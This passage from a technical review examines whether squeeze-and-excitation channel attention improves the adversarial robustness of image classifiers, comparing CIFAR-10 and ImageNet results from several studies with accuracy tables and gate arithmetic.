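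Better training can also raise robust accuracy by much more than these modules do. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 with 52.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, trained without extra data but with a more effective augmentation strategy. The best ResNet-18 with A3, trained with TRADES, reached 49.3%, about three points lower. A module that adds two points to a network at 44% might add nothing to the RobustBench network, especially if the module and the augmentation both work by reducing overfitting.

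## Why did plain squeeze-and-excitation lower robustness on CIFAR-10 when a version with a skip connection raised it?

Unlike CAS, CIFS, FSR and A3, SE has no training loss of its own, and network designers usually add it to every residual block, not just near the output. Huang and colleagues found that plain SE lowered the robust accuracy of a large CIFAR-10 network by about 0.6 points. With a skip connection around the SE block, robust accuracy was 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than without SE, depending on the attack and the reduction ratio. They suspect that plain SE suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly. The difference between the two versions is probably real, but no one seems to have tested this explanation directly. A comparison on a much smaller network found no loss from plain SE.

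### Eight networks on CIFAR-10

The test network has three stages of 11 bottleneck blocks each and is 16 times the standard width. Its blocks use pre-activation, so batch normalization (rescaling each channel to a standard mean and variance) and ReLU come before each convolution. Huang and colleagues trained it with TRADES for 100 epochs at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

They tried SE in several positions. In the table, x is a block's input, F(x) is the correction its convolutions compute, and G multiplies every channel by its SE gate. Accuracy is in percent, and the C&W attack takes 40 steps.

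| Design | Block output | Parameters | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SE | x + F(x) | 265M | 85.47 | 57.49 | 55.07 |
| Plain SE, r = 16 | x + G(F(x)) | 296M | 84.56 | 56.87 | 54.52 |
| SE after the 3×3 convolution, r = 16 | x + F(x), with G inside F | 273M | 85.26 | 57.10 | 54.77 |
| Identity-SE, r = 16 | G(x) + F(x) | 293M | 85.20 | 57.04 | 54.94 |
| Pre-SE, r = 16 | x + F(G(x)) | 293M | 85.81 | 57.31 | 55.32 |
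| Residual SE, r = 16 | x + F(x) + G(F(x)) | 296M | 85.75 | 57.86 | 55.95 |
| Residual SE, r = 32 | same | 281M | 85.22 | 57.98 | 55.54 |
| Residual SE, r = 64 | same | 273M | 85.61 | 57.77 | 56.05 |

Plain SE did worse than no SE on all three measures, although it added 31 million parameters. Residual SE did better than no SE under both attacks at every reduction ratio. At r = 16, residual SE was 1.0 points more accurate than plain SE under PGD-20 and 1.4 points more accurate under C&W. This is the cleanest comparison because a skip connection has no weights, so the two networks are the same size.

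Across repeated runs of the network without SE, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points under PGD-20 and 0.10 under C&W. If each result is the average of three runs, as in the final comparisons by Huang and colleagues, a standard deviation of 0.2 gives the difference between two networks a standard error of about 0.16 points. The gap between plain and residual SE is far larger than that, and plain SE's losses of 0.62 and 0.55 points are also unlikely to be chance. Residual SE's gains over no SE are less certain under PGD-20 (0.3 to 0.5 points) than under C&W (0.5 to 1.0). Residual SE did better in all six comparisons, but they share one baseline, so a baseline that was low by chance would inflate every gain.

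Extra capacity explains little of the gain. In the same paper, a plain wide residual network with 267 million parameters was only 0.4 points more accurate under PGD-20 than one with 128 million. Adding residual SE at r = 64 makes the network just 3% larger, yet the resulting network has the highest C&W accuracy in the table.

Huang and colleagues say that every SE placement from the original SE work lowered robustness, but their main table leaves out Pre-SE. Their supplement shows that Pre-SE lost 0.18 points under PGD-20 and gained 0.25 under C&W, so it may have had no effect on robustness.

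Residual SE also helped in the block that Huang and colleagues finally recommend, which splits the 3×3 convolution into groups of channels and feeds the output of some groups into others. The next table shows accuracy without residual SE and with it at r = 64.

| Dataset | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.29 → 86.55 | 59.48 → 60.48 | 56.94 → 57.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.32 → 60.22 | 33.46 → 33.88 | 29.65 → 29.91 |

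On CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from lower boundary error. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points and PGD-20 accuracy by 0.4, so the attack turned slightly more correct answers into wrong ones than before. The 0.26-point C&W gain on CIFAR-100 could be chance, since both networks had deviations of about 0.15. There is no plain SE version of this block to compare with, so these results support residual SE but don't show that the skip connection was necessary.

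None of these SE comparisons includes AutoAttack, and small differences under PGD can be misleading. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested friendly adversarial training, which starts with weak perturbations. One version lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.4 points under PGD-10 but by 2.5 points under AutoAttack. The C&W results make a similar gap less likely for residual SE, but C&W badly overestimated the robustness of CAS.

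### Gates between 1 and 2

Let u be one channel of the correction F(x), and s its gate. Plain SE adds s·u to the block's input. Huang and colleagues describe residual SE as the standard design with an extra skip connection around the SE module, so it adds

u + s·u = (1 + s)·u

Since the gate s lies between 0 and 1, the residual SE multiplier 1 + s lies between 1 and 2. Residual SE therefore always keeps at least the block's full correction to a channel, while plain SE nearly removes that correction when the gate is close to zero.

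The skip connection also limits how much the gates can favour one channel over another. In the worked example from the first section, the gates on channels 1 and 3 were 0.88 and 0.12, so channel 1 had 7.4 times the weight of channel 3. With residual SE, the multipliers would be 1.88 and 1.12, a ratio of 1.7. This ratio has no upper limit in plain SE, but in residual SE it always lies between 1/2 and 2. An attack could still move it from nearly 1/2 to nearly 2, almost a fourfold change.

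Huang and colleagues are referring to this effect when they say that the skip connection acts as regularization and keeps SE from suppressing or amplifying channels excessively. However, plain SE can amplify a channel only relative to the others, because its gates are always below 1.

Plain SE cannot completely suppress a channel in a residual network, because the block's ordinary skip connection carries the input x past the gate. If a channel has the value 3 in x and 1 in the block's correction, closing the gate still leaves 3. The ordinary skip connection already protects the features from earlier blocks, so the extra one adds protection only for each block's correction.

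### How a small shift can move a whole channel

Gates could also give an attacker an additional way to change the features. Suppose a perturbation changes a channel value by du and the channel's gate by ds. For small changes, the output of plain SE changes by

d(s·u) = s·du + u·ds

The first term is the perturbation's ordinary effect, reduced by the gate. The second term exists only because the gate depends on the image. The same gate multiplies every position in the channel, so this term rescales even the positions that the perturbation did not change.

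The size of ds depends on all the channels together. If a is the number that enters the sigmoid, then

ds = s·(1 − s)·da

and da is a weighted sum of the changes in all the channel averages, as long as the same hidden units stay active. Many tiny changes can therefore add up.

In a made-up example, an SE block has 256 channels and one active hidden unit. Each weight into the unit is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the weight from the unit to one channel's gate is −4. An attack that follows the gradient shifts each channel average by 0.02, up where the weight into the unit is positive and down where it is negative. The hidden unit then rises by 256 · 0.05 · 0.02 = 0.256, the gate's input before the sigmoid, a, falls by 1.02, and a gate of 0.50 drops to 0.26. Shifts with random signs would mostly cancel, typically moving the hidden unit by about 0.016 and the gate to about 0.48 or 0.52.

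The next table shows what the coordinated shift does to a correction that starts at 1 and falls directly by 0.02.

| Design | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SE | 1.00 | 0.98 | −2% |
| Plain SE | 0.50 | 0.26 | −48% |
| Residual SE | 1.50 | 1.24 | −17% |

Residual SE reduces the proportional change but not the absolute one. Its output changes by

d((1 + s)·u) = (1 + s)·du + u·ds

which has the same gate term as plain SE and a larger direct term. In the example, the correction falls by 0.24 with plain SE and by 0.26 with residual SE.

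The gate alone causes a proportional change of ds/s in plain SE and ds/(1 + s) in residual SE. Per unit change in a, these are 1 − s and s(1 − s)/(1 + s), respectively.

| Gate s | Plain SE | Residual SE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

This value never exceeds 0.17 for residual SE, but it approaches 1 for plain SE as the gate closes. However, a nearly closed channel adds little to the block's output.

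Proportional change is arguably the better measure, because later layers can adapt to the usual size of their inputs. But the next block receives the sum of x and the correction. If x is 3 in this channel, the sum falls by 7% with plain SE and by 6% with residual SE. The benefit of the extra skip connection therefore depends on the size of the corrections relative to the features they correct, and the ablation doesn't include that comparison.

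### Was the network with plain SE easier to attack?

The published accuracies suggest that plain SE lowered robust accuracy because the network misclassified more clean images, not because the attacks overturned more of its correct answers. Clean accuracy fell by 0.91 points, more than accuracy fell under either attack. Boundary error, the share of images classified correctly until they are attacked, was slightly lower with SE than without it, at 27.7% compared with 28.0% under PGD-20 and 30.0% compared with 30.4% under C&W.

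This doesn't entirely rule out the gates as a cause, because Huang and colleagues trained with TRADES and gave its penalty on changed predictions a weight of 6. If perturbations could easily change the gate values, the network would have to learn to limit those changes, which might reduce clean accuracy rather than make attacks more successful.

The Identity-SE results fit poorly with the suppression hypothesis. Identity-SE gates the skip path, so features from early blocks pass through one gate after another, and ten gates of 0.5 would shrink them to about a thousandth of their size. If suppression were the main problem, this design should have lost the most accuracy, but it lost less than plain SE under both attacks. The network may have learned to keep those gates close to 1, which only measuring them could confirm or rule out.

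A3 is also evidence against the idea that strong suppression is harmful in itself. Gonçalves and colleagues justify A3's bounded scaling factors on similar grounds, as protection against extreme amplification or attenuation. But at test time these factors lie between 0 and 1, like plain SE gates. If the activations sum to 1,000 and the marked channels account for half of that sum, A3 shrinks the marked channels to 10% of their size and the others to 90%, a ninefold difference. A3 still slightly raised AutoAttack accuracy. It acts only once, so it may avoid problems that arise when 33 blocks all have gates.

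A simpler explanation is that plain SE makes the corrections too small. Before training, the input to the sigmoid is usually close to zero, so the gates start near 0.5. Plain SE therefore roughly halves each block's correction, while residual SE multiplies it by about 1.5. The gradients reaching the convolutions are also about a third as large with plain SE. The last convolution in each branch could compensate by learning larger weights, but weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, discourages this. Weaker corrections throughout a deep network could lower clean accuracy without making correct answers easier to overturn, which matches the results.

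Two simple controls would help separate these explanations. The first is to multiply the corrections by a constant 0.5 or 1.5, with no gates. If the constants reproduced the gap between plain and residual SE, the gates' dependence on the image would be irrelevant to that gap. The second is to use 2s as the multiplier. These gates start near 1 but can still close completely, so if they worked as well as residual SE, its advantage would not come from preventing suppression.

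An experimenter could test the attack route by running the network on attacked images with the gates fixed at their values for the corresponding clean images. Any recovery in accuracy would show how much of the damage passes through the gates. A new attack on the network with fixed gates would then show whether an attacker can do as much damage without changing the gates.

### Other channel-attention comparisons on CIFAR

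Pang and colleagues compared SENet-18, a small network with SE blocks, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used standard adversarial training and reported each network's results from the epoch with its best PGD-10 accuracy, which limits the effect of robust overfitting. When generating the training perturbations, they ran batch normalization with either the current batch's mean and variance or stored averages from earlier batches, and they trained each network both ways. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18, then SENet-18.

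| Batch normalization | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current batch | 82.52 → 82.20 | 53.58 → 54.01 | 48.51 → 48.72 |
| Stored averages | 83.48 → 84.11 | 53.64 → 53.90 | 48.75 → 48.95 |

SENet-18 was about 0.2 points more accurate under AutoAttack in both versions. This difference is no larger than the run-to-run deviations Huang and colleagues report, and Pang and colleagues report none, so it is best read as no clear effect. Still, the result makes it less plausible that plain SE generally lowers robustness on CIFAR-10. Extra capacity is unlikely to have hidden such a harm, because with r = 16, SE blocks after all eight residual blocks of a ResNet-18 would add only about 87,000 weights, less than 1% of the total.

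The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify why their results disagree. Huang and colleagues used a network more than 20 times as large, with 33 blocks instead of eight, and trained it with TRADES. If small initial corrections are the problem, the extra depth could matter because more blocks would have to compensate for them. Peng and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own ImageNet results to the reduction ratio, but Huang and colleagues tested plain SE only at r = 16.

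Weight decay also differs between the experiments, and it has a large effect on robustness. Huang and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴, and Pang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴. When Pang's group raised weight decay from the lower value to the higher one for a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.9% to 53.8%, a gain about twice the largest gap between plain and residual SE under any attack. With standard adversarial training, the same change raised it from 48.7% to 52.2%. Clean accuracy barely changed in either case. Comparing two architectures at the same weight decay is fair only if that value suits both equally well, and SE may change the best value because it changes the size of the corrections. Repeating the comparison of plain and residual SE at both values would show whether the gap remains.

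Other forms of attention have been tested less thoroughly. *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) added a different attention module to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy rose by about 1.5 points and clean accuracy by a similar amount, so most of the benefit may have come from better classification. The paper tested against PGD and C&W attacks and predates AutoAttack.

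CBAM, the convolutional block attention module, computes gates for channels and then for image positions. *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2021) compared ResNet-50 with and without CBAM on datasets that included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CBAM network resisted perturbations computed on a VGG-16 better than plain ResNet-50 did, but ResNet-50 did better when each of the two was tested on perturbations computed on the other. Some error rates reached 100% after ten PGD steps, which suggests that these networks had no adversarial training, so the results are weak evidence about whether CBAM would add to the benefits of adversarial training.

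ECA, or efficient channel attention, replaces SE's two-layer network with a short filter that runs along the list of channel averages, so each gate depends on only a few neighbouring channels. *Lightweight Channel Attention for Efficient CNNs* (2026) compared ECA with SE on CIFAR-10 under ordinary training. A ResNet-18 reached 94.97% accuracy without attention, 95.20% with SE and 94.68% with ECA. On MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, ECA did best, with 93.10% compared with 92.80% for SE and 92.63% without attention.

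Plain SE slightly helped both small networks in ordinary training, so its 0.91-point loss of clean accuracy in the large TRADES network isn't typical of SE on CIFAR-10. Adding ECA to the ablation by Huang and colleagues would be useful because its gates can close completely, like those of plain SE, but an attacker could influence each one through only a few channel averages instead of thousands. If ECA also lowered robust accuracy in that network, coordinated shifts across many channels would be an unlikely cause.

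## Does squeeze-and-excitation add robustness on ImageNet at equal parameter count?

On CIFAR-10, plain SE lowered a large network's robust accuracy by about 0.6 points and made no clear difference to a small one. On ImageNet, Peng's group found that plain SE raises robust accuracy under PGD-10 by 1.5 to 1.8 points, even when the other layers are made smaller to offset the parameters it adds. Nearly all of this gain comes from classifying more clean images correctly, and the group did not measure the effect of SE alone under AutoAttack. Two SE networks trained elsewhere had lower AutoAttack accuracy than their counterparts without SE.

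### Adding SE to ResNet-50

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet to find out which components make a network more robust. To keep the compute manageable, they used Fast-AT for 15 epochs with a perturbation limit of 5/255. They tested the networks with PGD-10 on the full validation set at limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

The SE block has a reduction ratio of 4 and comes directly after the 3×3 convolution in each bottleneck block, where there are fewer channels than at the end of the block. The table shows its effect on the accuracy (in percent) of an otherwise standard ResNet-50.

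| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD-10, 2/255 | PGD-10, 4/255 | PGD-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.56M | 56.09 | 42.66 | 30.43 | 12.61 |
| ResNet-50 with SE | 27.73M | 57.83 | 45.09 | 32.64 | 14.01 |

SE adds 2.17 million parameters, or 8.5%, so this comparison isn't at equal parameter count. Still, the extra parameters probably explain little of the 2.2-point gain at 4/255. Enlarging the 3×3 convolutions to 5×5 added 20 million parameters and raised accuracy to 32.77%, and SE reached about the same accuracy with a tenth as many added parameters.

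However, SE was one of several changes that produced gains of this size over the study's fairly weak baseline. Moving a downsampling step from the network's first layers into its first residual block added 2.7 points, and replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function that multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid, added 3.6 points. Neither change added parameters.

### Paying for SE with narrower layers

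In the same study, Peng's group then added its best changes one at a time, keeping the total near 26 million parameters. When they added SE, the network already had 27 residual blocks, compared with 16 in ResNet-50, and different channel widths and first layers. They narrowed all four stages to offset the parameters in the SE blocks. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 34.86% to 36.61%, and clean accuracy from 57.82% to 60.57%.

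The parameter counts aren't quite equal, because the total grew from 25.85 to 26.15 million. But when the group later deepened its finished network from 26 to 46 million parameters, robust accuracy rose by 2.2 points, or about 0.1 points per million. At that rate, the extra 0.3 million parameters would add about 0.03 points.

*RobArch* gives one result per network. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues trained each network three times and evaluated each trained copy three times, giving nine values per network. The next table shows the averages for the SE step, with standard deviations in parentheses.

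| Measure | Without SE, 25.9M | With SE, 26.2M | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.00 (0.45) | 60.22 (0.28) | 2.22 |
| PGD-10, 2/255 | 46.59 (0.52) | 48.95 (0.08) | 2.36 |
| PGD-10, 4/255 | 34.90 (0.31) | 36.43 (0.17) | 1.53 |
| PGD-10, 8/255 | 15.85 (0.28) | 16.43 (0.05) | 0.58 |

The nine values come from three training runs, so they aren't independent. Even if all the variation comes from training, the 1.53-point gain at 4/255 has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain at 8/255 is less certain but still more than three times its standard error.

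In relative terms, SE raised robust accuracy over the network without it by 5% at 2/255 and by about 4% at the two larger limits. The gain in percentage points shrinks more as perturbations grow, mostly because the networks classify fewer images correctly.

### More correct answers, but no better protected

Clean accuracy rose more than robust accuracy at 4/255. The next table shows where each step's gain came from in *Robust Principles*. The last column gives the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack.

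| Network after each step | Clean | PGD-10, 4/255 | Boundary error | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05 | 30.59 | 25.46 | 54.6 |
| New depths and widths | 57.85 | 33.87 | 23.98 | 58.5 |
| New first layers | 58.00 | 34.90 | 23.10 | 60.2 |
| SE added | 60.22 | 36.43 | 23.79 | 60.5 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 62.02 | 39.65 | 22.37 | 63.9 |

Adding SE was the only step that increased boundary error. It contributed 37% of the total improvement in clean accuracy but only 17% of the improvement in robust accuracy. In the single runs of *RobArch*, boundary error rose by one point at the same step.

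This is less damaging to SE than it may look, because the images that a better network newly gets right are probably hard ones, close to the decision boundary, where an attack can easily overturn them. Boundary error could then rise even if every other answer were as safe as before. The last column roughly corrects for this by dividing boundary error by the number of correct answers. On that measure, SE makes almost no difference, while SiLU makes a difference of 3.4 points.

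Even so, the result doesn't suggest that the gates counteract perturbations, for example by turning down over-activated channels. If they did, a larger share of correct answers should stay correct under attack.

The training curves are consistent with SE simply helping the network fit the data. Peng reports in *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, the supplement to *Robust Principles*, that lower training loss went with higher robustness and that no catastrophic overfitting occurred. By contrast, most of the last-epoch gain from CIFS on CIFAR-10 came from reduced robust overfitting. The ImageNet networks had little opportunity for robust overfitting because they trained for 15 epochs on 1.28 million images.

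A direct test would compare the SE network with a plain network of the same size that matches its clean accuracy, for example because it was trained longer. If the two had equal robust accuracy, the gates would have no effect on robustness apart from their effect on clean accuracy.

### SE with SiLU

The hidden layer of a standard SE block uses ReLU. Peng and colleagues replaced this ReLU with smoother functions, first in a ResNet-50 that used ReLU everywhere else. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 32.64% to 33.63% with SiLU and to 33.55% with GELU. Versions of SiLU with learnable parameters did no better than SiLU.

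The result reversed once the rest of the network used SiLU as well:

| Main activations | ReLU inside SE | SiLU inside SE |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, in ResNet-50 | 32.64 | 33.63 |
| SiLU, in the combined design | 39.48 | 38.24 |

In the combined design, SiLU inside SE also lowered clean accuracy from 62.04% to 60.32%. *RobArch* therefore kept ReLU in the SE blocks and used SiLU everywhere else. The 1.24-point loss is several times the usual variation between runs in *Robust Principles*, though *RobArch* doesn't report repeated runs for this comparison.

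Peng and colleagues don't explain the reversal. It may involve the inputs to the SE block, since channel averages can be slightly negative after SiLU but not after ReLU. A ReLU in the hidden layer would still switch some units off, while a second SiLU would pass small signals through nearly everywhere and might make the gates respond to more of the noise in the features. Measuring how much the gates change under attack in the two versions would test this.

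The two networks in the table also differ in depth, width and first layers, so the main activation may not have caused the reversal. Either way, the best SE design for one network can be the wrong one for another. Similarly, in the same study, combining three channel-width settings that each helped on their own gave a less robust network than using the best of them alone.

### The RegNet comparison

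RegNet is a family of image networks whose block widths follow a simple rule. RegNetY networks have SE, and RegNetX networks don't. The number in each name gives the approximate computation per image, in billions of operations. *RobArch* trained two sizes of each type with Fast-AT.

| Network | SE | Parameters | Clean | PGD-10, 2/255 | PGD-10, 4/255 | PGD-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
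| RegNetX-3.2GF | No | 15M | 57.26 | 45.74 | 33.85 | 15.37 |
| RegNetY-3.2GF | Yes | 19M | 59.15 | 47.09 | 34.82 | 15.51 |
| RegNetX-8GF | No | 40M | 60.26 | 48.98 | 36.89 | 17.22 |
| RegNetY-8GF | Yes | 39M | 63.61 | 52.26 | 40.15 | 19.21 |

In the larger pair, the network with SE has slightly fewer parameters and is 3.3 points more robust at 4/255, about twice the gain in the controlled test. SE may not account for all of this gain, because the two networks also differ in depth and width, which the same study found can change robust accuracy by several points at a fixed size.

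The smaller pair suggests that these differences could matter. In it, the network with SE has about a quarter more parameters but is only 1.0 points more robust at 4/255 and 0.1 points more robust at 8/255. This gain is smaller than the larger pair's despite the extra parameters, which would be odd if SE were the main difference within each pair.

In both pairs, clean accuracy rose at least as much as robust accuracy, as it did in the controlled test. In the larger pair, clean accuracy rose by 3.35 points and robust accuracy at 4/255 by 3.26, so boundary error hardly changed. In the smaller pair, clean accuracy rose by 1.89 points and boundary error by 0.9.

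SE blocks don't guarantee robustness. EfficientNet-B5, which has SE blocks and 30 million parameters, reached 33.3% under the same training and attack. That is close to the 33.1% reached by ResNeXt-50, a ResNet-50 variant with 25 million parameters and no SE blocks.

### Two papers, one body of evidence

*RobArch* and *Robust Principles* can't count as independent confirmations of each other. *Robust Principles* has nine authors, including all seven from *RobArch*. Both papers report the same figures for ResNet-50 with SE, to two decimal places, at all three limits. Only the baseline changed, from 30.43% to 30.59% at 4/255, which reduces the reported gain from 2.21 to 2.05 points. The RegNet results are also the same.

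So are the AutoAttack accuracies of the finished networks, at 44.14% (small), 46.26% (medium) and 48.94% (large). The finished networks in *RobArch* omit the first batch normalization in every block. *Robust Principles* doesn't list that change among its design principles, but its small network has the same clean and AutoAttack accuracy as the one in *RobArch* after standard adversarial training. Either *Robust Principles* reuses results from networks with this change, or its description leaves the change out. The effect is probably small, since omitting the normalization added only 0.4 points under Fast-AT.

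The new evidence in *Robust Principles* is its repeated runs, which make it unlikely that the gain is due to chance. But these runs use the same training method and attack as the first paper, so any weakness in those would affect both papers.

### What is missing under AutoAttack

Peng and colleagues report large gains in AutoAttack accuracy for their complete designs. With standard adversarial training, redesigning ResNet-50 raised its accuracy from 34.96% to 44.14% at 4/255, with almost the same number of parameters. But the redesign added SE along with new depths, widths, first layers and a new activation function, and no result isolates SE's effect.

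*RobArch* came close to measuring this effect. To check whether Fast-AT results carried over to standard adversarial training, the group also trained three networks with the standard method. One was the parameter-matched network with SE, before its activation function was changed to SiLU.

| Network | PGD-10, Fast-AT | PGD-10, standard training | AutoAttack, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.43 | 39.66 | 34.96 |
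| Matched network without SE | 34.86 | not tested | not tested |
| Matched network with SE | 36.61 | 45.67 | 41.44 |
| Finished small network | 39.88 | 48.19 | 44.14 |

Training the network in the second row and running AutoAttack on it would give the missing comparison. Under Fast-AT, SE accounted for 1.75 of the 6.2 points separating ResNet-50 from the matched network with SE. If its share were the same under AutoAttack, SE would add about 1.8 points, but the share could differ.

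SE in this design doesn't seem to make PGD much less effective, which offers some reassurance about gradient masking. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 4.7 points more than PGD-10 did for ResNet-50, and by 4.2 points more for the matched network with SE. With A3, this kind of gap grew to almost 10 points. The comparison is approximate because PGD-10 used all 50,000 validation images and AutoAttack only 5,000.

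Fast-AT is a greater concern because it can reverse the order of networks from different families. The three networks it ranked correctly all belong to the same family. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network modelled partly on vision transformers, reached only 10.5% with Fast-AT, about 20 points less than ResNet-50. With a training method suited to it, a ConvNeXt-T reached 41.6% under AutoAttack, well above ResNet-50's 35.0%. Peng and colleagues attribute such failures under Fast-AT to differences in optimizers, learning rates and data augmentation. SE is a much smaller change than a new architecture, but its benefit could also depend on the training method.

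### SE networks trained elsewhere

Publicly released networks from outside Peng's group give a different result. The next table compares SE and plain versions of two ResNets, all adversarially trained on ImageNet and tested with AutoAttack.

| Network, without → with SE | Clean | AutoAttack | Change in boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 → 66.68 | 34.9 → 33.56 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.51 → 71.11 | 41.04 → 37.18 | +5.5 |

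SE lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3 points in the smaller network and by 3.9 in the larger one, even though the SE versions normally have more parameters. If the tests used the usual sample of 5,000 images, the 1.3-point drop could be chance, but the 3.9-point drop is unlikely to be sampling error.

These aren't controlled experiments. The networks have no repeated runs, and the plain ResNet-50 was trained with a different version of the code than the SE network. The SE blocks probably follow Hu's original design, with a reduction ratio of 16 instead of 4, so Peng and colleagues' explanation for the conflict with CIFAR-10 could also apply here.

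Although the two sets of results have opposite signs, SE raised clean accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points in both. It did not reduce boundary error at 4/255 in either, except for a half-point fall when Peng's group added SE to ResNet-50 without narrowing it. Boundary error rose more than clean accuracy in one set and less in the other. The attack, the training method and the SE design all differ between the two sets, so it isn't possible to tell which is responsible.

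More recent work on ImageNet has moved towards other architectures. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports state-of-the-art robustness with ConvNeXts and vision transformers, in a comparison that includes all three RobArch networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L reached 60.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 images, 11 points above Peng's largest network. ConvNeXt-L has almost twice as many parameters and trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, so its lead is weak evidence about the effect of SE. But ConvNeXt has no SE blocks, so a network can be far more robust than Peng's without them.

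Its successor, ConvNeXt V2, does rescale channels, using global response normalization. This layer divides each channel's overall size by the average size across channels, then multiplies the channel by that ratio and a learned weight. It then adds the original channel back, as residual SE does. The layer has no small network to compute the gates, so it adds very few parameters, and comparing networks with and without it would require almost no correction for capacity. No one seems to have published such a comparison for adversarially trained networks on ImageNet.

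## What explains the different results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet?

Peng and colleagues attribute the conflict to the reduction ratio r, which was 4 in their ImageNet networks and 16 in Huang's test of plain SE on CIFAR-10. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Peng's group, high ratios, which make the hidden layer very narrow, did lower robustness. But SE still helped at r = 16, so the ratio can't explain the opposite results. Because this experiment used CIFAR-10, the dataset can't be the whole cause either. The training method and network size are more plausible causes, though no one has tested either for plain SE.

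### The reduction-ratio sweep

Peng reports the experiment in the supplement. The network is a WRN-22-10 with nine basic blocks, 27 million parameters, and three stages of 160, 320 and 640 channels. The table gives accuracy in percent after standard adversarial training, and the last column gives AutoAttack accuracy as a share of clean accuracy. The hidden widths and added weights are based on the assumption that r divides each block's output channels.

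| r | Hidden units in stages 1, 2, 3 | Weights added | Clean | AutoAttack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SE | – | – | 83.82 | 48.38 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 80, 160, 320 | 1.61M | 86.95 | 49.14 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 40, 80, 160 | 0.81M | 86.75 | 49.13 | 56.6 |
| 8 | 20, 40, 80 | 0.40M | 86.48 | 49.11 | 56.8 |
| 16 | 10, 20, 40 | 0.20M | 84.97 | 48.89 | 57.5 |
| 32 | 5, 10, 20 | 0.10M | 83.61 | 48.20 | 57.6 |
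| 64 | 2 or 3, 5, 10 | 0.05M | 82.90 | 47.44 | 57.2 |

AutoAttack accuracy hardly changes between r = 2 and r = 8, falls slightly at r = 16, and drops below that of the plain network at r = 32. At r = 64, each SE block in the first stage compresses 160 channel averages into two or three numbers, which then determine all 160 gates. If ReLU sets these numbers to zero, the gates no longer depend on the image. Such a block could still learn to keep every gate close to 1 and leave the features almost unchanged, so the drop in accuracy probably comes from how the network trains rather than from what it can represent.

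Extra capacity doesn't explain the gain at low reduction ratios. At r = 4, SE adds 0.8 million parameters and raises AutoAttack accuracy by 0.75 points. Peng's plain WRN-28-10 has about 10 million more parameters than the plain WRN-22-10 but is only 0.07 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

The explanation does not easily account for the result at r = 16. At that ratio, SE raised the accuracy of Peng's network by 0.51 points under AutoAttack and 0.40 under PGD-20, whereas plain SE at the same stated ratio lowered the PGD-20 accuracy of Huang's network by 0.62 points. Increasing r from 4 to 16 lowered the PGD-20 accuracy of Peng's network by only 0.48 points.

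Peng also argues that the sweep makes residual SE unnecessary, but the sweep doesn't include residual SE. Huang and colleagues varied r for residual SE and found that ratios from 16 to 64 gave almost the same PGD-20 accuracy. Perhaps the extra skip connection prevents the harm that a narrow hidden layer does in plain SE. Training the WRN-22-10 with residual SE at r = 64 would test this.

### What r means in each study

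Comparing the two groups by r is misleading because they seem to divide different channel counts by it. The effective reduction ratio (the number of gated channels divided by the number of hidden units) avoids this problem. Neither group reports it, but their parameter counts allow an estimate.

Public implementations set the SE block's hidden width differently. In PyTorch's RegNet code, the width is a fraction of the number of channels entering the residual block, although the SE block gates the output of the 3×3 convolution. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.backbones.seresnet* bases the width on the residual block's output channels instead, with a default reduction ratio of 16.

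Peng and colleagues say their ImageNet design follows RegNet. RegNet blocks normally have the same width throughout, so dividing the input channels by 4 gives an effective ratio of about 4. In a ResNet-50 bottleneck block, however, the 3×3 convolution has only a quarter as many channels as the block's output. The next table shows the RegNet rule applied to ResNet-50.

| Stage | Blocks | Gated channels | Hidden units, first block | Hidden units, other blocks | Weights added |
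|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 16 | 64 | 18,432 |
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 64 | 128 | 114,688 |
| 3 | 6 | 256 | 128 | 256 | 720,896 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 256 | 512 | 1,310,720 |

With 7,056 bias terms, the total is 2,171,792 parameters, which matches the reported increase of 2.17 million. Dividing the gated channels by 4 would add only 0.63 million. The effective ratio therefore appears to be 1 in 12 of the 16 blocks, so the hidden layer in those blocks doesn't compress the channel averages.

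The same kind of calculation works for Huang's network, which has 11 bottleneck blocks in each of three stages. Suppose the 3×3 convolutions have 256, 512 and 1,024 channels and the blocks output four times as many. The network then has 265 million parameters, as reported. Plain SE gates the block's output, so at r = 16 it adds

11 · 2 · (1,024² + 2,048² + 4,096²) / 16 ≈ 30.3 million

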